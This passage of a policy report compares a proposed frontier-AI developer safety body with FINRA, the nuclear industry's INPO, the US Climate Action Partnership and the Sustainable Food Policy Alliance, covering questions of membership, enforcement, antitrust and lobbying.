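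By early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched.

### Why three members would start a second body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, which seems suited to this work. One likely reason for creating a separate body is that three companies that agree can move faster by themselves. Every Forum member appoints a director, and Meta was a member when its chief executive publicly opposed the federal plan.

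Money and staff are another problem. Hassabis wrote that a testing body would need substantial funds to hire first-rate technical people and run large-scale tests. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the Forum's entire income of $3 million in fiscal year 2025 would have paid for about three engineers.

The Forum's board would also be a poor judge of member companies, because it is made up of their employees. A new body could have independent directors from the start, and it could later seek official recognition without first persuading Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to accept its rules.

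Microsoft's absence from the companies planning SAFA is the hardest to explain, because its chief executive and head of AI both backed Hassabis's proposal. Microsoft may be waiting to see the membership rules.

The working group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, though it could include them later if their models became capable enough. Being left out saves a company the cost of the tests, but it also lets competitors write rules the company may later have to follow. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules.

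SAFA's power to decide which models need testing makes Thomas's complaint more serious. A low threshold would burden small companies with tests that Google could easily afford, while a high one would exempt a competitor that was catching up. For this reason, Thomas wants a government agency to set the threshold. He would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Illinois's law, and later base the threshold on capability.

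### What the law gives FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit, but federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, so expulsion effectively puts a firm out of business. The legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress let associations of brokers register with the SEC and discipline their members.

The SEC controls FINRA by reviewing its new rules, and it can change or delete existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas explains that this oversight is a constitutional requirement as well as a safeguard, because courts do not let a private body make binding rules unless a government agency approves them.

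SEC supervision also gives self-regulators in the securities industry some protection from antitrust law. Courts infer an exemption where applying antitrust law would conflict with the SEC's work, but Congress did not write a general one. Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show the limits of this protection.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Court let him sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that the Exchange's members charged. The Exchange won, despite the per se rule against price-fixing, because the SEC had authority over commission rates and had actively used it.

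SAFA would be in a weaker position than the Exchange was in *Silver*, because the Exchange had a federal supervisor for much of what it did. If SAFA found that a member had released a model without the required tests, it could publish the finding and expel the company, but the company could carry on selling the model. To make expulsion more effective, the remaining members might ask cloud providers not to host the model. The expelled company could then sue those members for organising a boycott, and petitioning immunity would not protect them.

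A contract could give SAFA some power. Members might agree, for example, to pay fines or to let SAFA publish the results of failed tests. But a company could refuse to sign, or leave when its contract ended.

Thomas thinks a full version of FINRA for AI needs a statute. Congress would have to make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force, turn CAISI into a supervising agency and create an antitrust exception for safety work.

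He suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. CAISI would approve the resulting standards, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that didn't meet them, a real penalty for developers that want government contracts.

### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear power companies built a strong self-regulator that has no legal powers of its own. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by December the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the US belongs to it.

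INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team of around 20 people, some of them on loan from other power companies, spends about two weeks watching operators work, checking maintenance and interviewing managers. The people on loan run similar plants, so they are hard to fool, and they take home ideas for their own plants. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO gives its grades to the companies but doesn't publish them. It has announced them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant faces the people whose business an accident there would damage. The industry's jointly owned insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets a company's premiums.

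Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes a case where embarrassment was not enough. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's top management, and its two most senior executives soon left.

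Peach Bottom can support arguments both for and against self-regulation. INPO identified the problem before the government acted, and its letter probably helped to remove the people responsible. But the plant kept running badly until a regulator with the power to close it intervened, and SAFA would have no such regulator to back it.

Nuclear operators also had little reason to want one another to fail. In the 1980s most of them were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio could help one in Georgia without losing a customer. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a failed test at OpenAI might benefit Anthropic greatly. They share some of the nuclear industry's fear of a common disaster, since a serious incident at one company could bring new laws on all of them, but it's less clear that they would lend their best engineers to fix a competitor's model.

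Thomas thinks competition helps enforcement, because some developer will always want the rules enforced against the others. Developers may well report each other's violations, but the same motive is also likely to lead them to lobby the standards body for rules that only their competitors will find difficult to meet. The steel conduit makers did much the same to makers of plastic conduit.

INPO leaves lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which the industry formed in 1994 by merging several older groups. NEI lobbies Congress and argues the industry's case before the NRC. The same power companies fund both organisations, but keeping them separate lets INPO's inspectors criticise a plant without worrying about how this will affect efforts to pass a bill. NEI can also fight a proposed rule without casting doubt on the inspections.

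NEI is broader than INPO. Its members include reactor makers, fuel suppliers and engineering firms, but all depend on nuclear power. Frontier developers have the Forum to share technical knowledge and may soon have SAFA to set standards, but they have no equivalent of NEI, only the broad technology associations.

### Influence through standards

A standards body can still affect the law without lobbying. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set requirements for training nuclear plant workers. By then the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was developing a system for accrediting training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC decided to rely on that instead of writing a rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had wanted binding requirements. The NRC issued a rule in 1993, but plants could generally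 meet it by keeping their INPO accreditation.

INPO's idea of good training thus became, in effect, the government's. But Congress and the court, rather than INPO, decided that the requirement would be binding, against the NRC's preference.

SAFA could have the same kind of influence. If it has certified a list of auditors by the time Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, companies and officials may use the list to judge which auditors are competent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Two of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to check models. Somebody would have to decide which organisations are good enough, and SAFA would be an obvious place for officials to look.

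The White House has reportedly asked the three companies to settle standards first. That would give them even more influence, because officials would start from the companies' draft.

Congress could not tell from any of this whether the companies support a particular bill. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFA's tests might be useful under either bill, and a developer could work hard on them while lobbying against both.

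### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers some of the same issues. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord also mentions possible future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start".

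The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

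The three founders of SAFA are the only companies that take part in all three efforts:

| Company | In the Forum, June 2026 | Planning SAFA | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | No | Yes |

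In the short run, the Accord will act before SAFA does. The companies must choose auditors before SAFA is likely to have certified any, and the January standards will cover part of what SAFA planned to write. Meta and Nvidia will presumably have a say in those standards, even though their chief executives reportedly helped stop the federal plan. If the six companies settle on a weak minimum, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may find it harder to justify a stricter, more expensive one to their shareholders.

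Over time, the Accord could make SAFA more useful. An instruction to hire an auditor specifies very little about what the auditor should do. One firm might spend a week reading policies, while another spends six months testing models with full access to the developer's systems, and both could report that the developer had passed. Customers and officials could not compare the results without a common standard, which a one-page agreement cannot supply.

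The Accord therefore probably creates more work for a body like SAFA than it removes. It also weakens the founders' control over that work, because the White House has brought other companies into the discussion and could ask someone else to write the detailed rules.

### The case against self-regulation, and the reply

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

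Kahn also describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year it had this power. SLCG used public records of complaints and disciplinary cases to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on investors' securities cases, so it is not neutral, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

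All this happened at a self-regulator with compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, and the results can be worse without them. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time the programme had no outside inspections and no serious penalties, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without doing much to earn it.

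Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory and independent audits of companies' compliance with the standards. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

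Thomas replies that careful design can limit the conflict of interest. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and he would give an AI body a similar majority of independent members. If the body failed to write a rule its supervising agency requested, the agency could impose its own. He also argues that an ordinary government regulator would have trouble paying engineers $1 million a year, and that it is less independent now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

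These are good arguments for a self-regulator under a public agency, which is what the companies first wanted. They support the case for SAFA much less, because most of Thomas's safeguards depend on a supervisor that SAFA would not have. SAFA could adopt an independent board on its own, but its founders would still control the money, and nobody could write a rule in its place if it failed to act.

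A better defence of SAFA is that the government's recent efforts have also been poor. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, then lifted the restrictions after informal talks. In August it reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that a mixture of officials would run the reviews and that open-weight models appeared to be exempt. A private body with published tests would at least let companies know what to expect.

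That is a reasonable case for SAFA as a temporary measure. For SAFA to become more than that, Congress would have to pass a law giving it a supervisor. The companies that want such a law would have to lobby for it against Meta, Nvidia or anyone else who preferred the voluntary version.

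## The United States Climate Action Partnership

Large companies have lobbied before for a law that their own trade associations opposed. In January 2007, ten of them joined four environmental groups to form the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which asked Congress for a mandatory national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Broad business groups fought such a limit, partly with dues from USCAP's members. USCAP was a splinter coalition, a small body that companies form when they disagree with an association they belong to or have left. It got much further than frontier AI developers have. Its members agreed on detailed terms for a bill, and the House of Representatives passed one that drew heavily on those terms.

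### From blocking a limit to asking for one

Many large emitters spent the 1990s resisting any limit on emissions through a lobby called the Global Climate Coalition. Vormedal (2011), in *States and Markets in Global Environmental Governance*, reports that the coalition commissioned studies predicting that a 20% cut in emissions would destroy 1.1 million jobs a year. BP and DuPont left in 1997, Shell and several carmakers followed, and the coalition closed in 2002.

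By then regulation was coming from outside Congress. The European Union started a carbon trading scheme in 2005, and by 2006, 28 American states had climate plans of their own. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. A company with plants in many states had much the same reason to want a single national rule as a frontier developer has today.

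Six companies and four environmental groups negotiated the partnership in secret, according to Vormedal. It launched publicly on 22 January 2007. *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007), from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), names ten founding companies: four power companies (Duke Energy, FPL Group, PG&E and PNM Resources), four manufacturers (Alcoa, Caterpillar, DuPont and General Electric), the oil company BP America and the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The environmental groups were Environmental Defense, NRDC, the Pew Center on Global Climate Change and the World Resources Institute.

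The partnership's members wanted a cap-and-trade system. The government sets a limit on total emissions, issues an allowance for each ton within the limit, and lowers the limit over time. Companies can buy and sell the allowances. If one power company can cut a ton of emissions for $15 and another would have to spend $40, the first can make the cut and sell its spare allowance to the second for $25. Both are better off, and total emissions stay within the limit.

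Companies can agree on all of this and still disagree about who gets the allowances. The government can auction them or give them away, and the partnership expected them to be worth trillions of dollars over the life of the system. Each allowance an electricity company received free was one an oil company might have to buy.

### Bargaining by consensus

Each member company or group paid $100,000 a year and had to send its chief executive to long negotiations, according to the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol in *Naming the Problem* (2013). Professional mediators from the Meridian Institute guided the talks. The partnership made decisions by consensus, so a company that disliked a term could hold out for a better one.

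In May 2007, the partnership doubled in size and General Motors became the first carmaker to join, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. Climate Action Partnership Doubles, More CEOs Call for Cap on Carbon* (2007). By January 2009, it had 26 companies and five environmental groups.

The partnership was influential early on because it surprised people. After hearing several of its chief executives testify, Senator John Warner, a Republican, told them, "you've got my attention". He and Senator Joe Lieberman then wrote a cap-and-trade bill. But the partnership had not yet agreed on how many allowances should be free, and Duke Energy, which burned a lot of coal, thought the bill gave electricity companies too few free ones.

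Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, therefore worked against the bill, as did the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. Rogers spent more than $2.8 million on lobbyists, according to Vormedal. In June 2008 the bill got 48 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed. Duke, a founder of the partnership, had helped to stop the kind of law the partnership existed to promote. It had not broken a promise, because the members had agreed only on principles.

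### The blueprint

The partnership spent the rest of 2008 negotiating the details. On 15 January 2009, five days before President Obama took office, it published *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009). C2ES's *Summary Overview* calls the document a direct response to federal policymakers who had asked for a detailed consensus. (C2ES is the later name of the Pew Center.)

The blueprint would have cut emissions to 80–86% of their 2005 level by 2020 and to 20% by 2050. It recommended giving local electricity and gas distributors about 40% of the allowance value at first, so that household bills would not jump. Because distributors are regulated, they would have to pass the benefit on to customers. Other large emitters would receive free allowances to cover costs they could not recover from customers. All of these allocations would shrink over time.

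Companies could also meet part of their obligations with offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions not covered by the cap, for example by protecting a tropical forest. Generous limits on offsets made tough targets cheaper to meet, so the members most concerned about costs could accept the targets that the environmental groups wanted.

Several concessions depended on one another. Under the agreement on coal, new plants would have to meet an emissions standard, but some members supported this only if Congress also paid companies to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. The estimated payment for the first projects was $90 a ton.

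A footnote let each member lobby for its own preferred 2020 target within a wide range, from a 14% cut to a 20% cut. The blueprint was also vague on whether federal law should override state climate programmes, saying mainly that the two should be compatible and avoid conflicts that raised costs. The partnership reached a detailed agreement partly by leaving preemption, an issue that now divides AI developers, to Congress.

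### What carried over into Waxman-Markey

Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey used the blueprint as a foundation for the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called the Waxman-Markey bill, as Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) reports. A comparison with the text that the House passed supports this:

| Term | Blueprint | Waxman-Markey |
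|---|---|---|
| Capped emissions in 2020, as a share of 2005 | 80–86% | 83% |
| In 2030 | 58% | 58% |
| In 2050 | 20% | 17% |
| Annual limit on offsets | 2 billion tons at first, rising to at most 3 billion | 2 billion tons |
| Lowest starting price at auction | About $10 a ton | $10 a ton |
| Power plant capacity eligible for carbon capture payments | About 72 gigawatts | 72 gigawatts |

Two groups could easily choose a $10 minimum price independently, but they are much less likely to both choose 58% and 72 gigawatts. The bill also gave electricity distributors a large share of free allowances, as the partnership had asked, but left out the blueprint's proposed standard for the carbon content of transport fuel.

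The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. If the eight Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed by 211 votes to 220.

### Members on both sides of the fight

At least nine of the 26 companies in the partnership also belonged to associations that opposed the bill or would not support it. BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell were members of the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against cap and trade in the summer of 2009. Duke belonged to a coal lobby, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity. PG&E, PNM Resources, Exelon, General Electric and Johnson & Johnson were members of the US Chamber of Commerce. The number is probably higher, since companies of this size usually belong to many associations.

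Duke left the coal lobby in 2009. According to the Climate Investigations Center's *Coal's Lonely Lobbyists*, Duke said the group was "constrained by influential member companies" that would not support a climate law in 2009 or 2010. The three oil companies stayed in the Petroleum Institute, even though Greenpeace had called on Shell and BP to leave.

The most public break was with the Chamber. One of its executives had suggested a trial of climate science like the 1925 Scopes "monkey trial" over the teaching of evolution. *Changing alliances shape climate-change debate* (Baker, 2009) recounts that PG&E quit in September 2009. *PG&E Leaves Chamber of Commerce Over Climate Issue*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes a letter in which PG&E's chairman, Peter Darbee, accused the Chamber of "disingenuous attempts to diminish or distort" the reality of climate change.

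PNM Resources and Exelon followed within days. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Exelon, the country's largest nuclear power generator, stood to earn more than $1 billion a year in extra profit from the pending law, because a price on carbon would raise its competitors' costs but barely change its own. Apple, which was not in the partnership, resigned from the Chamber on 5 October. Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member. General Electric and Johnson & Johnson also stayed, saying only that the Chamber did not speak for them on climate.

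The Chamber changed its wording more than its policy. On 29 September, after the first three resignations, it issued a statement that NRDC called full of contradictions. It still opposed the House bill, and in February 2010 it went to court to challenge the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It did not endorse a market-based climate policy until 2021.

Four resignations did little harm to the Chamber, which had a huge membership, and the companies most opposed to the bill had good reason to keep paying dues. But the departures made it harder for the Chamber to claim that business was united, which may be the most a few members can achieve by leaving a broad association.

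### Three departures from the partnership

On 16 February 2010, BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their membership. The two oil companies objected mainly to Congress's changes to the partnership's blueprint. It would have made fuel suppliers responsible for emissions from their customers' vehicles, but the Waxman-Markey bill gave refiners only about 2% of the allowances.

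ConocoPhillips (2010) complained that the House bill and the Senate proposals treated transport unfairly, penalised American refineries against foreign ones, and ignored natural gas as a way to cut emissions. A BP spokesman told AFP that concessions to the coal industry could keep demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years (*Companies leave US climate coalition*, 2010). A carbon price should otherwise push electricity companies from coal to gas, which emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide. Caterpillar, which sells mining equipment, also called the proposed laws unfair, according to IndustryWeek's *Caterpillar, ConocoPhillips, BP America Leave Climate Coalition* (2010).

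In late 2009 the oil companies had tried to change the terms by circulating a plan within the partnership to replace refiners' obligations with a fee on fuel that drivers would pay. The partnership apparently never accepted the plan. Because the partnership worked by consensus, a member could block a new position but could not undo one that everybody had already signed.

Shell stayed, and the partnership said three other companies had joined over the previous year. Inside Climate News thought the departures might free it to take stronger positions. That was possible in principle, but the partnership had advertised its breadth and was now losing oil companies just as it needed votes from senators in oil states.

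The Senate never voted on a cap-and-trade bill in that Congress. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up because no version could get close to 60 votes. No Republican senator would support one.

### Rival explanations of the failure

Many of the campaign's supporters blamed the recession or President Obama, who they thought had put health care first and done too little for the climate bill. Skocpol rejects both explanations because health reform became law in March 2010 under the same president and in the same economy. She also points out that the White House helped find the last votes for Waxman-Markey in the House.

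She puts much of the blame on the partnership's strategy. Its leaders assumed that Republicans would support a bill if big companies endorsed it. The plan depended on those Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to vote no. But the Republican Party had been moving right on the environment for two decades, and in 2009 its politicians had more to fear from conservative activists than from a few chief executives.

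The partnership had no comparable support among voters. Health reformers had spent $47 million on a network of unions and local groups that could pressure members of Congress in their own districts. Climate campaigners spent heavily on advertisements that said little about what the bill would do for an ordinary family. Opponents said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

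Skocpol also argues that companies had the stronger bargaining position in the partnership. A company could negotiate the best terms available while still belonging to an association that was trying to defeat the bill. The environmental groups needed a law and needed the companies to stay, so they kept making concessions on free allowances and offsets.

Frontier developers could have the same problem even in a coalition with no environmental groups. If one developer badly wants a law and another would be content with none, the first will make most of the concessions. The second can also let a broad association oppose whatever the two agree on.

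Skocpol's critics thought she read too much into a narrow defeat. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* accepts part of her analysis, but argues that without the filibuster (which creates the Senate's 60-vote requirement) or the recession, the bill would have passed and everyone would now be praising the partnership's strategy. This is plausible, since the House had already passed the bill. But the partnership knew the Senate's rules, so a strategy that would work only under different rules was still a poor one.

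Another reply, Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, disputes the comparison with health care. A partial health reform still helps the people it covers, whereas a weak carbon price may do too little to prevent dangerous warming. On this view, passing a bill in Congress is at best half the task, and a strategy that could pass only a weak law might not be worth copying.

The comparison is also limited because Senate Democrats passed health reform without a Republican vote, while regional interests divided them on climate. A better grassroots campaign might have kept more Democrats in line, but it seems unlikely to have produced 60 votes.

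Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013), in *The Too Polite Revolution*, reach a more mixed verdict after interviewing more than 75 people. They give weight to the economy, the president's priorities and the shift among Republicans, but also find that environmental groups underestimated the backlash against the House vote and started their Senate campaign too late. They add that the two sides had very unequal resources. In the two years before Obama took office, the electricity, oil and gas industries spent nearly $492 million on lobbying of all kinds, while the environmental groups spent about $35 million.

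The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode matched lobbying records on Waxman-Markey with estimates of which companies would gain or lose from it. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that they found lobbying by expected losers significantly more effective than lobbying by expected winners. A coalition of companies that expect to benefit from a law may therefore need to outspend its opponents just to match their influence.

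These competing explanations are largely compatible. The 60-vote rule and the change in the Republican Party made any climate law unlikely in 2010, and the partnership's design left it with few other options when its business members failed to win over Republican senators.

### Did the companies want a law?

The companies said they wanted climate legislation, but some probably wanted to shape a law they thought they could not stop. Bartosiewicz and Miley conclude that companies joined to influence legislation they believed was imminent and to keep the EPA from writing its own rules. Vormedal similarly attributes the change in business lobbying to the growing threat of regulation, along with uneven rules and new markets.

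*Polluting industries as climate protagonists* (Grumbach 2015) warns that the debate over the bill's failure neglected, and sometimes obscured, what the industries actually preferred. A company's public support for a law is weak evidence of what it prefers, because a company that would prefer no law has good reason to support a mild one if the alternative is a harsh one.

The members' interests differed widely. Exelon would have gained from almost any carbon price. Duke was the third-largest emitter of carbon dioxide in America, and Rogers had become convinced that regulation would come whatever the coal industry did. He had also seen an earlier trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain give electricity companies 97% of their allowances free. Duke could therefore gain a great deal from helping to shape the rules, even if Rogers would have preferred no regulation.

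If a company supports a law only because it seems inevitable, its support should weaken when the law starts to look avoidable. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which cost the Democrats their sixtieth vote. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership four weeks later. The timing fits this prediction, but the oil companies had been complaining about the terms for months, and ConocoPhillips said when it left that it still wanted mandatory federal limits.

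Several frontier developers began asking for federal rules after a serious incident had alarmed the public and while states were passing their own laws. If that pressure faded, a coalition formed because of it could lose the members that cared least about the result.

### The partnership and the five questions

The partnership could take a position on specific legislation, and unlike most associations, it included numbers in its demands. But it took two years to go from principles to a blueprint, and a bill was already before the Senate for part of that time. AI legislation can move faster, as the developers found in Illinois, where the bargaining took a few months.

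The partnership's members were unevenly committed once supporting climate legislation required sacrifices. PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon left the country's largest business lobby, although at least Exelon expected to profit from the law. BP and ConocoPhillips left the partnership when the bill's terms became unfavorable to them, and Duke had opposed an earlier bill for the same reason. Most members gave up little by supporting a cap in general, so their support is weaker evidence of how firmly they would have held to it.

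Antitrust law was not a serious obstacle. The partnership included rival oil companies and rival carmakers, but they asked Congress to limit emissions rather than agreeing among themselves to cut output or raise prices. Petitioning immunity therefore covered their main activity.

Some members left the broad associations, but many stayed. Oil companies kept paying the Petroleum Institute while it fought a bill based on their own blueprint. This let them benefit whichever side won, and it gave senators a good reason to doubt how much they wanted the law.

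The partnership did not get a law passed, but it clearly affected the text of Waxman-Markey and may have affected the House vote, where a few changed votes would have defeated the bill. The main problem was that its members could agree on what Congress should do but could not win over the Republican senators on whom their plan depended. Free-riding, which Olson thought small groups could overcome, was a lesser problem, because the members paid their dues and did the work.

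## The Sustainable Food Policy Alliance

Danone North America, Mars, Nestlé USA and Unilever United States left their trade association before forming a coalition, whereas several members of the climate partnership kept funding associations that fought the partnership's bill. The four food companies had belonged to the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA), the main lobby for American food makers for more than a century. Seven other companies also quit GMA, and in July 2018 the four launched the Sustainable Food Policy Alliance. The alliance has asked for stricter rules than GMA traditionally wanted, but it is hard to find one that the alliance won. The departures had a clearer effect on GMA.

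### The dispute over labels

GMA fought proposals to require labels on food with genetically modified ingredients. Fortune (2016) reported that Washington State's attorney general was seeking $14 million from GMA over an alleged "elaborate scheme" to secretly fund a campaign against a labelling measure.

GMA preferred SmartLabel, a voluntary code on the packet that shoppers could scan with a phone to reach a web page about the product. Some members thought this made the information too hard to find, according to Quartz's *The death of the “Big Food” era is imminent*. Campbell Soup broke with most of the industry and put GMO information on its labels.

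Members also disagreed about sugar. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had redesigned the Nutrition Facts panel to show how much sugar a manufacturer had added. GMA supported a new panel but criticised the added-sugar line, and later petitioned the FDA to delay the change (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Mars and several other members were already using the new panel and protested loudly. They had paid for new packaging and disclosed their added sugar, so a delay would mainly help competitors that had done neither. A frontier developer that already publishes its safety tests could fall out with a technology association for the same reason.

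Both disputes grew out of changes in what people bought. The largest American processed food companies lost 4% of their market share between 2011 and 2016, partly to newer brands that promised simpler ingredients. Some big companies responded by starting or promoting similar brands, which benefited from disclosure rules that hurt older products.

### Who left, and why

Campbell announced its departure in July 2017, and Nestlé followed three months later. Of the first eight companies to leave, only Campbell gave specific reasons, according to KPBS's *Powerful Food Lobby Group Loses Members Amid Industry Culture Clash* (2018). Food Industry Executive (2017) described the companies as "pretty tight-lipped". Mars's statement, which the nutrition professor Marion Nestle quoted in her blog post *Defections from the Grocery Manufacturers Association* (2017), contained almost nothing specific to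 Mars or the association.

| Company | Announced | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell Soup | July 2017 | "Philosophical differences" over issues such as GMO labels and the new nutrition panel |
| Nestlé | October 2017 | None at first; later said that consumers wanted more transparency and action on issues like climate change |
| Dean Foods | By 5 December 2017 | Wanted to put its limited time and resources elsewhere |
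| Mars | By 5 December 2017 | Could pursue its business objectives more effectively by other means |
| Tyson Foods | December 2017 | None; spoke of "a more global discussion about the future of food" |
| Unilever | December 2017 | A yearly review of its memberships and more focus on its sustainability plan |
| Cargill | By 5 January 2018 | Could meet its business objectives outside GMA |
| Hershey | By 5 January 2018 | None known |
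| Danone North America | By July 2018 | None known |
| DowDuPont | By July 2018 | None known |
| Kraft Heinz | By July 2018 | None known |

Quartz reported that executives privately complained about GMA's management, its outdated bylaws and its refusal to compromise. The label disputes therefore probably explain several of the eleven departures, but not all of them. Tyson and Cargill, which sell mainly meat and grain, had less at stake in sugar labeling.

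Saving money may also have mattered. *How Membership Dues to the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) Are Spent* (Paddock, 2020) reports that GMA's general members paid dues based on their sales. The largest companies therefore had the most to save. They could also manage without an association. Nestlé, for example, hired more of its own lobbyists after it left.

### What the departures cost GMA

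GMA's tax returns allow a rough estimate of the lost dues. ProPublica's *Consumer Brands Association*, which reproduces the returns under the group's later name, shows that programme revenue fell from $23.1 million in 2017 to $16.6 million in 2018 and $13.6 million in 2019. Programme revenue includes dues, conference fees and similar income. From the 2018 return, Paddock puts dues alone at $14.3 million, or 86% of that year's total. If the share was the same in the other two years, annual dues were about $5.6 million below their 2017 level in 2018 and $8.2 million, or 41%, below it in 2019. This is close to the guess of a lobbyist who told Quartz that GMA might lose half its financial strength.

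The eleven companies did not cause all of GMA's financial trouble. Programme revenue fell by $11.5 million between 2015 and 2017, before most of the departures took effect. GMA also ran a $6.4 million deficit in 2018, when it paid its outgoing president, Pamela Bailey, $4.7 million.

### A small alliance with a hired lobbyist

The four companies launched their alliance on 12 July 2018. According to High Plains Journal's *4 companies launch sustainable food policy alliance*, it covered consumer transparency, the environment, food safety, nutrition, and the people who work in the food supply chain. The four companies had combined annual revenue of more than $200 billion, but the alliance started with a few of their employees and some outside consultants.

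The alliance has stayed small. Grantable's *Sustainable Food Policy Alliance*, a summary of its tax filings, lists revenue of exactly $800,000 in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. If the four members split this equally, each paid $200,000 a year, less than half of what members of the Frontier Model Forum appear to pay. The officers each worked about two hours a week for the alliance and took no salary from it.

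The alliance promised to be open about how it made decisions, but its launch statement gave no voting rule. Its four members had already worked together on these issues, so they could easily avoid arguments by starting with positions they shared and leaving out the rest. Any member that lost a vote could also have threatened to leave and take a quarter of the funding with it.

The alliance registered to lobby in 2019, which the Forum has not done. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Sustainable Food Policy Alliance* lists contacts with the Senate, the FDA, the Agriculture Department (USDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its hired lobbyists have included a former staff director of the Senate Agriculture Committee and a former senior adviser to an agriculture secretary. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying records, puts the alliance's total spending from 2019 through 2025 at $1.28 million,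 and GMA spent nearly twice as much in 2017 alone.

The alliance was still active in the last quarter of 2025, when it reported spending $50,000. It named no particular bill and described its purpose as "general food and agriculture issues".

### What it asked for and what happened

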